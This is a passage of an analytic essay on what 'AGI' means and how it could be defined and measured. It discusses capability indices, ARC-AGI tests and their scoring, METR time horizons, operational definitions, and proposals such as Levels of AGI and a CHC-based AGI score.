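C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences. GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

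The zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, because only the differences matter. The published index uses another scale, on which *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. No number on this index marks human level, so these scores can't be read like IQ scores, where 100 is the human average.

The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability, so it can't be evidence that capability has a single dimension. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is "of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index is still useful for following progress. Its estimates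 closely matched separate estimates of how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit).

A survey of one model can't reveal a common factor, because there are no differences between models to analyze. If GPT-4 does well in twenty domains, those results don't show whether models that are better at law are also better at chemistry.

### Learning efficiency

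Chollet argues that skill is only a product of intelligence. Developers who know a task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and neither method requires the system to be intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. The measure must also account for the scope of the tasks and how far they differ from what the system has met before.

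Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after fifty. The first may be the better learner, or she may have started with more knowledge because she grew up playing a nearly identical game. This is why Chollet wants tests to control for both experience and *priors*, the knowledge a system begins with.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter go further and leave efficient use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. This is a good reply to definitions that reward small brains or fast computers, but it does not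 refute Chollet, who is concerned with how much a system must already know or experience. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, because an agent that takes longer to understand an environment usually collects less reward.

#### From colored grids to games

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and then apply it to a new grid. The tasks avoid language and school knowledge and rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Every task is different, so memorizing earlier answers should not help.

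*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the tests developed. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition result in 2024 was 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models made a breakthrough around that time. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with tasks that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30.

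The foundation now believes that developers' training has weakened both tests, intentionally or not. A model can generate new grid tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, potentially millions of times. By the time it is tested, it has had far more practice than a person who has never seen such a puzzle. As evidence, the foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC code for colors, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that.

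Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Language models know far more than a newborn child, though it is hard to say how much of that knowledge helps with colored grids. Two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of relevant experience, so the score alone does not measure learning efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so they have to explore, figure out how the game works and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. Legg and Hutter had discussed such "dynamic tests", in which someone learns during the test, and noted that a computer could replace the costly human tester.

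A benchmark that requires models to discover how to win comes closer than most to meeting Conner's demand that a generally intelligent system form its own goals. But the prompt includes "Your goal is to win", so someone else still sets the models' ultimate goal.

The foundation tries to prevent players from succeeding through luck or preparation. Players acting at random must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some easy first levels. To check that two games differ, the designers see whether one program can solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it can, the games are probably too similar. Testing uses 110 private games, which are harder than the 25 public demonstration games and mostly work differently from them.

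#### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions the player takes the first time it plays a game. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI system that takes *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, so a system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Because the ratio is squared, a system that tries everything until something works scores very low.

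A system that beats the human baseline on a level can score up to 115% on it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, both give this limit, although the formula printed in the paper would allow about 132%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, and no system can score more than the combined weight of the levels it has finished. The table shows how these rules affect four imaginary players.

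| Performance in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes level 1 at the human baseline, then fails | 6.7% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 3 at the human baseline, then fails | 40% |
| Finishes all five levels with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Finishes all five levels at the human baseline | 100% |

The third player can win the whole game but scores less than the second, who cannot. This is reasonable for a measure of efficiency, but it means we can't tell from a score of 25% what share of the games a system can finish. When the foundation released the test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.50%, on the private games the foundation uses for commercial models.

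The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that, for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. An average person might still fail some games, and the baseline for each level leaves out people who did not finish that level.

Reasoning does not count as an action, so a system can think for an hour before each move without losing points. The foundation reports the cost of each run separately. "Efficiency" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means using few moves in the game. It does not directly measure computing power or how much training prepared the system for the game.

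Researchers also disagree about which ability limits the scores. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from a team at Duke. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that models can perceive the games well enough and that hand-built strategies do not carry over to new games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance. The Duke result does not settle the disagreement, because a good strategy for one game could make up for poor perception. If perception is the main obstacle, low scores are weaker evidence that models learn inefficiently.

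A capability survey usually provides little evidence about learning efficiency, because it measures skills the model already has and researchers rarely know what went into the training. They could measure learning efficiency by inventing a game or a language and recording how many examples the model needs to learn it. Wu and colleagues partly did this when they added worked examples to their base-9 test, which greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy. But GPT-4's training data probably included material on base 9, so some of the gain may have come from prompting it to use skills it already had.

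### Three hard cases

The three meanings can give very different verdicts on the same system.

| Case | Breadth | Score on a common factor | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low | Depends on the tests | None |
| Broad system that cannot learn | High for familiar human tasks | High | None |
| Fast learner that knows little | Low at first | Low at first | High |

The calculator in Marcus's objection has no breadth, and it never improves at anything, because its makers built in all its skill. The common factor is less helpful for judging it. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a mathematics test had the highest loading, at 0.96, so a language model's mathematics score is an excellent guide to its other scores. Someone who applied that rule to a calculator could conclude that it is also good at history. The factor describes a pattern among the models in the sample, and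 calculators don't follow it.

The broad system is harder to judge. A machine with ten thousand fixed skills might handle nearly every task in a survey but be unable to learn a new card game. It would meet the informal definition of general intelligence until people invented enough new tasks. Legg and Hutter describe a smaller machine of this kind, a bundle of programs for the usual types of IQ question, which could get a respectable IQ score but be next to useless for anything else. Their formula would rate the larger machine lower than a survey would, because that machine could not adapt to environments outside its stock of skills. It would fail even at the coin game if its makers had not foreseen the coins' bias.

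The fast learner resembles a young child. Legg and Hutter ask whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on how much time we allow. Experience alone may be enough to solve a hard problem immediately, and a patient person may eventually solve it by trying every possibility, so they conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. A survey of what a child can do on the first day of school would miss this ability almost completely, and so would a set of benchmarks.

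Chen and colleagues' slow chess master is like the broad system, but less extreme. If he and his faster rival started with the same knowledge and practiced equally hard, the rival is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and she would probably be better at learning a game nobody has played before.

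## What an operational definition of AGI has to specify

Two people could agree that "general" means breadth, look at the same test results, and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI, because one counts a task if the system succeeds half the time and the other only if it succeeds almost every time. An operational definition should prevent such disagreements. The idea of an operational definition is about a hundred years old, and the early arguments over it help show what a definition of AGI can and can't achieve.

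### From procedures to purposes

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise new ways to measure pressure, and began to think about what a concept could mean where nobody had a way to measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as *operationalism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that this view splits even length into several concepts. For example, people measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman thought these were strictly different concepts, and that scientists could use one name for both only for convenience, provided the two procedures agreed wherever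 both were possible.

The standard objection is that a property is not the same as a procedure for detecting it. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how psychology students learn to define anger operationally by signs such as loudness of voice or blood pressure. But if anger were nothing more than a loud voice, anyone singing loudly would be angry, and nobody could be quietly angry. Nor could anyone ask whether loudness was a good measure of anger, because it would be correct by definition. Similarly, if a company defined AGI as scoring 90% on its own benchmark, the benchmark's construct validity would be guaranteed by definition. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far. Later psychologists kept operational definitions but used them provisionally, to specify which observations they would take as signs of a property.

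The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a better account of what such definitions are for. He described *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a sharper one that suits a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be more exact, similar enough to the old one to keep its intended uses, fruitful for further work, and as simple as those aims allow. These aims can conflict. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the new classification was more useful to them, even though it went against ordinary usage. An explication is therefore better or worse for a purpose, rather than correct or incorrect, and a concept can have several.

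The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept only changes the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it often doesn't matter if the original problem is lost. Strawson's worry is more serious for AGI, because whoever changes the subject may profit from it. If a firm promised its investors AGI and then defined the term as something easier, the definition could be exact and still mislead them. Carnap's requirement that the new concept resemble the old one gives some protection, and so does stating the definition's purpose. A definition that suits an economist who forecasts wages may not suit a regulator who would rather have a false alarm than miss a dangerous system.

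### What the informal definition leaves open

Chen and colleagues started from the definition "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but nearly every word of it leaves something undecided. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the same point about "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Applying such a definition requires setting at least ten parameters, and changing any one of them can change whether a system counts as AGI.

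"Cognitive tasks" doesn't specify the *task population*. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could pass those exams and still be unable to book a holiday. It would then be an AGI if the population were exam questions, but not if it were the tasks in an office assistant's working week. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel.

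An operational definition also has to specify how much weight each task gets. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Four tasks in one family therefore count twice as much as a task with no others in its family, rather than four times as much. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for the same models changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

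A definition that compares a system to "a human" still has to specify the *reference group* and the *level required*. Most people can't translate a sentence from Finnish into Korean, so a system that does it badly beats the average human but loses to every professional translator. If professionals are the reference group, the definition must also state how many of them the system has to beat. A system that ranks 40th among 100 translators passes if the required level is the median but fails if it is the top ten.

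When a model is compared with people, how hard those people try can matter as much as who they are. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human testers by looking for the task length at which their success rates are equal. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, that length is 35.9 minutes, not the 444 billion in the title.

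A definition of AGI that uses the phrase "almost all" needs an *aggregation rule*, which is a way to combine scores from different domains into one result. A system with excellent scores in nine domains and a terrible score in the tenth can pass if the rule averages the scores, but it fails if the rule sets a minimum for every domain.

A definition that refers to "a system" has to specify the *system boundary*, or what counts as part of the system. Language models alone are mediocre at chess at best, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model with internet access could download a chess engine and play better than any human. Whether the model passes a chess test therefore depends on whether the system includes what it can download. The comparison with humans requires the same choice, since a person with a chess engine also plays superhuman chess.

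The words "can do" don't settle what *help and attempts* the tester allows. Whether the agent that got an iPhone app into Apple's App Store succeeded depends on whether the rules allow people to step in, as they did five times. If the rules excuse only interventions that weren't the agent's fault, it failed, because it caused one of the five.

The definition also has to specify *novelty*, meaning how new the tasks must be to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future version of o3, an OpenAI model, that can find any web page and run any code it needs, but cannot learn a skill from experience unless its developers update its training. It might pass a test made of familiar kinds of task but fail one that required it to learn an unfamiliar job in its first week on the job. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight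 meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks and whether the system encountered the test's tasks or data during training.

The informal definition doesn't mention *autonomy*. Chen and colleagues count a system that only answers questions, like the Oracle of Delphi, as generally intelligent. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires "highly autonomous systems", which would rule out the oracle. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition can require autonomy, exclude it or grade it, as long as the choice is explicit. Otherwise a judge can't know whether answering a user's prompts is enough.

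Finally, the definition has to specify who certifies the result and whether later changes to the test apply to past results. A developer that writes, runs and judges its own test may well decide borderline answers in its own favor, whereas an outside panel could fail the system on the same answers. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2025 that independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI under their contract. Changes to the test matter because a system that scored 85% when the pass mark was 80% would no longer pass if the organizers raised the mark to 90%, unless the new mark applied only to later tests.

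### Reliability: five hours or 27 minutes

The remaining parameter is how often a system must succeed. METR's work shows how much depends on it. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, most of them in software, takes a skilled person, and then has AI models attempt them. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which in a simple form is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The model's *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b to the observed successes and failures.

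On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded when it published the result in 2025. At 80% success, the horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from one curve, so they can be used to estimate its slope, b, at about 0.58 and then calculate the horizon for other success rates.

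| Success rate required | Longest task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |

The calculated values are rough because they assume that the curve keeps its shape for very short tasks. Suppose a definition of AGI required a system to handle tasks that take a person an hour. Based on the curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 71% of these tasks, so it would pass if the required success rate were 50% but fail if it were 80%.

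Even the ranking of models can change with the required success rate. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at 50%, but at 80% it was behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, whereas *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a difference of roughly five times. The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 is uncertain because METR had few long tasks, and METR's upper estimate was over 20 hours.

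The pattern of failures matters as well as the rate. If a model with a 50% success rate always failed on the same tasks, an employer could learn which tasks not to give it, but if its failures were random, she would have to check every result. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon stands for the amount of human labor a model can replace, not how long the model can work on its own, and that models usually finish much faster than people.

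### Can we do without a definition?

Chen and colleagues would probably consider ten parameters excessive. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they say that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" and that people recognize clear cases without one. But an arbitrary threshold can be useful. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 49, yet the police couldn't enforce a rule against driving "too fast" without choosing some number. The threshold is also only part of the problem, because people disagree about what to measure for AGI. With baldness, they at least agree to count hairs, even though nobody knows exactly how few make a man bald.

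People also disagree about which cases are clear. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Others thought it was a marginal improvement at best. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people were thinking of different kinds of work. Chen and colleagues' argument would succeed for a system that passed under every reasonable choice of parameters, because nobody would have to choose between them. But showing that a system does this would require more testing than any single definition requires.

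Another argument is that people will never agree on a definition. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts from politics, art and morality *essentially contested*. Competent users keep disagreeing about them because the concepts both describe and evaluate. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie identified, but does not claim that it meets all of his conditions. Calling something intelligent praises it, the concept has many parts, and people revise it as new cases appear. If intelligence is essentially contested, better test results alone will not end the dispute about AGI.

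A claim about AGI can be judged even if the concept is essentially contested. Some scholars consider privacy essentially contested too, but a court can still decide whether a hospital broke a particular privacy law, because the law specifies what counts as a violation. People can still argue about whether the law protects the right things. Someone who claims to have built an AGI can likewise state a definition, so that critics can challenge the definition and the evidence separately.

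Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus and makes bad science worse, because no result can refute a claim that is vague enough. Researchers may explore a model freely, find something interesting, and then present it as if they had set out to test a hypothesis. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might reduce some of these problems, but they still want to drop the goal, partly because people value AGI as a single unifying vision for the field, and partly because the word attracts so much hype.

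This is a good argument about what researchers should aim for, but it is less useful to someone assessing a claim that a company has already made. An assessor who wishes nobody used the term "AGI" still has to find out what the company means by it and whether the claim is true. Asking for the ten parameters helps with this, and it fits the paper's own call for specificity. A claimant who supplied all ten might find the result worth reporting without the word "AGI".

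Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that reaching AGI would not be a milestone. The builders of the atomic bomb could be in no doubt that they had succeeded, and the bomb changed the world at once. AGI would be different, they argue, because a technology's economic effects depend on decades of adoption. They also see a fatal flaw in each kind of definition:

- *Impact*: a definition such as outperforming people at most valuable work describes the world as well as the system. However capable an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society doesn't let it experiment on patients.
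- *Internal workings*: it is hard to observe whether a system understands or plans as people do, and systems can pass behavioral tests without doing so.
- *Behavior on benchmarks*: developers can train for the benchmark without making the system useful.

The point about impact is persuasive, and it means a laboratory test can't establish that a system would replace most workers. The problem with benchmarks is a reason to use new and secret tasks rather than give up on definitions. Even if a declaration of AGI should change nobody's plans, it can still be true or false. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI. Investors and customers may act on such a declaration, so they need some way to check it.

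### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for deciding whether an existing definition of AGI could serve as a public standard. The definition is rated low, partial or high on each of five criteria: whether independent people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results, whether its position on autonomy is explicit, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether the same rule keeps a comparable meaning over time. There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements.

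A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise it. The audit does not rate these answers, since a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. Aguilera Briones applied the five criteria to one example of each of five types of definition.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
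|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks as well as people | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an educated adult's cognitive profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new tasks efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

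The paper then examines an invented but typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first type of definition could support this claim, and only if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. The fourth type requires a system to match the same educated adult across the whole profile, and the models in the study behind it had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Current systems also did not qualify as AGI under the third and fifth types, and the second type could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These conclusions rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems could change them. The explanation of why they differ would still hold, because "better than an educated adult" can mean better at some tasks or at least as good at all of them.

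The ratings are much less secure. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them into types and scored them, and acknowledges that this shows plausibility rather than validity. No independent raters have tried the criteria, and nobody has applied them to cases that someone else selected. The lowest ratings went to a definition that Aguilera Briones assembled from common phrases, so some of its vagueness may come from the reconstruction. A defender could raise its score by adding a fixed list of tasks and a named reference group.

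The criteria also don't mention reliability or the system boundary by name. A careful rater might mark a definition down as hard to test if it left them unspecified, but another might not notice. The paper gives written rules for each rating, so several people could fairly easily score the same definitions and compare their scores. They might not agree closely, since even the experts who reviewed benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately.

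## Definitions that compare a system with human cognition

Because the informal definition compares an AI system with a human, many attempts to make it precise begin by measuring people. Three proposals work out this comparison in detail, and Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, co-wrote two of them. The proposals differ in which people they use for the comparison and how they combine the results, so they could lead to different conclusions about a system even if each of its answers were scored the same way.

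### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI. The scheme rates a system's *performance*, or how well it does a task compared with people, and its *generality*, or the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
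| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
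| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The scheme answers Marcus's question about why a calculator or Siri isn't an early AGI. Siri ranks above ChatGPT for performance, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI". Bubeck's team had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 six months earlier, but Morris and colleagues also stated what the next level would require.

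The reference group above level 1 is adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English it is people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes sense for a single task, but the group changes with each task. If the tasks include professional work, a Competent AGI would have to translate as well as the median translator and read X-rays as well as the median radiologist. No human can do most professions' work at that level, so a "Competent" system would have a far wider range of skills than any person.

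It is also unclear who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But the Expert level requires a system to beat 90% of people who can draw, which is much harder.

Morris and colleagues discuss but do not settle which tasks should count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some should be compulsory. They also do not propose a benchmark. Their definition requires success on "most" cognitive tasks, which 60% would satisfy, but they later say that the required share will probably be very high and give 90% as an example of a possible rule. A system that succeeds on 75% of tasks would meet the definition but fail the 90% rule.

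They suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Once a system passes most of it, including the new tasks, any remaining failures may be too unusual to matter in practice. Adding tasks is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the share of tasks passed hard to interpret. Testers who look for failures will add harder tasks than testers who take theirs from an office worker's diary, so the same system could score 60% with the first group and 95% with the second.

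Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme, which has two columns for generality, treats it as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. Five levels would distinguish a system that can do a quarter of office work from one that can do nearly all of it, but someone would still have to list the tasks.

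Morris and colleagues also don't fully specify what counts as part of the system. They note that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write prompts that get its best results. A rating of Expert therefore describes DALL-E 2 together with a skilled user. On the human side, they argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety equipment, since that is what it would replace.

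### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it measures this with a numerical score. To make the definition testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory comes from about a century of studies in which researchers gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

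Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a full score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about the probability of dice rolls | 4 | 10 |
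| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
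| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This definition is much more specific than Levels of AGI about which tasks it covers, although it uses descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions. A person decides whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular data set as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to reword questions or write similar ones, in case a developer has trained on the originals. These rules make the definition harder to train for than a fixed benchmark.

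Hendrycks and colleagues accept the disadvantage that two careful graders can reach different scores. They gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning, whereas Bubeck had called its drawing of a unicorn undeniable evidence of reasoning. They also gave it no points for theory of mind, although researchers had reported in 2024 that it matched people on false-belief stories. The reports used different tests, and a grader who requires consistent success will be stricter than one who looks for any success. But GPT-4's score of 27% depends on the standard used, and another grader could reasonably have given it a few more points.

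The reference group itself might not pass. Many well-educated adults could not describe Iran's Guardian Council, let alone also judge musical notes and solve competition mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability rather than someone with a college degree. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

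#### What the 57% means

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* presents the result as showing that GPT-5 is roughly halfway to AGI. But some of the missing points are harder to gain than others. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks, 23 are in three domains where it scored no higher than GPT-4: memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came mostly from reasoning, vision, hearing and mathematics, where it now has the maximum score. Similar progress in those areas would still leave the total well short of 100%.

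The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain an equal weight of 10% to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. Within the domains, planning is worth one point, the same as drawing circles with a computer mouse. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 52%. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed, as a defender of text-based models might, would raise it to about 63%.

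The memory storage tests, on which GPT-5 scored zero, measure whether a system can keep new information over days, such as a user's grocery list or a rule for formatting a balance sheet. They don't measure whether it remembers the beginning of a conversation. GPT-5 could compensate by rereading a long record of earlier conversations, just as it could compensate for unreliable recall of facts by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task depends on weeks of experience.

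Whether to count external memory is a decision about where the system ends. Someone with a poor memory can run a business by writing everything in a diary, and an employer might not care where the information is kept. Hendrycks and colleagues are interested in memory itself, so for them the diary doesn't count. In a forecast of which jobs AI could do, the diary should count if it works.

#### Later scores and criticism

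Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release. GPT-5's score of 57% is not an estimate for the models of late 2026, though anyone can score a newer model with the published method.

The definition also did little to settle a dispute the following month. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Marcus then turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made instead of the definition he had helped to write. Forrester thinks several of these requirements describe superintelligence. An operational definition can settle such arguments only if both sides agree to use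 it before they know the result.

Another criticism is that the ten domains leave something out. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then remarks that it looks awful. The post uses such behavior to argue that language models lack something most people have, although nobody can say precisely what it is. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework covers social understanding through common sense, reading facial expressions and theory of mind. A hairdresser could pass tests of all three and still make the remark, because knowing that a comment will hurt someone is different from deciding not to make it.

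### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also divide cognition into ten faculties but do not add up the scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some tasks that most people can do.

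The system and a large sample of people would take the same tests, which the developers would not have seen. The system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The sample should represent adults with at least a secondary education. This reference group is much more definite than "a well-educated adult", because researchers can recruit it and report its results. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for lacking good comparisons with people.

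The result is a *cognitive profile*, which shows where a system is strong and where it is weak. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- The system is below the human median in at least one faculty, so it will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- It is above the median in all ten, so it will probably do well in many real settings.
- It is at the 99th percentile in all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further checks, because no sample includes everything people can do.

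Burnell and colleagues do not name a profile as the threshold for AGI, and their illustrations use imaginary systems. Profiling a real system requires good tests for all ten faculties. They identified the largest gaps in testing for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and in March 2026 launched a public competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five.

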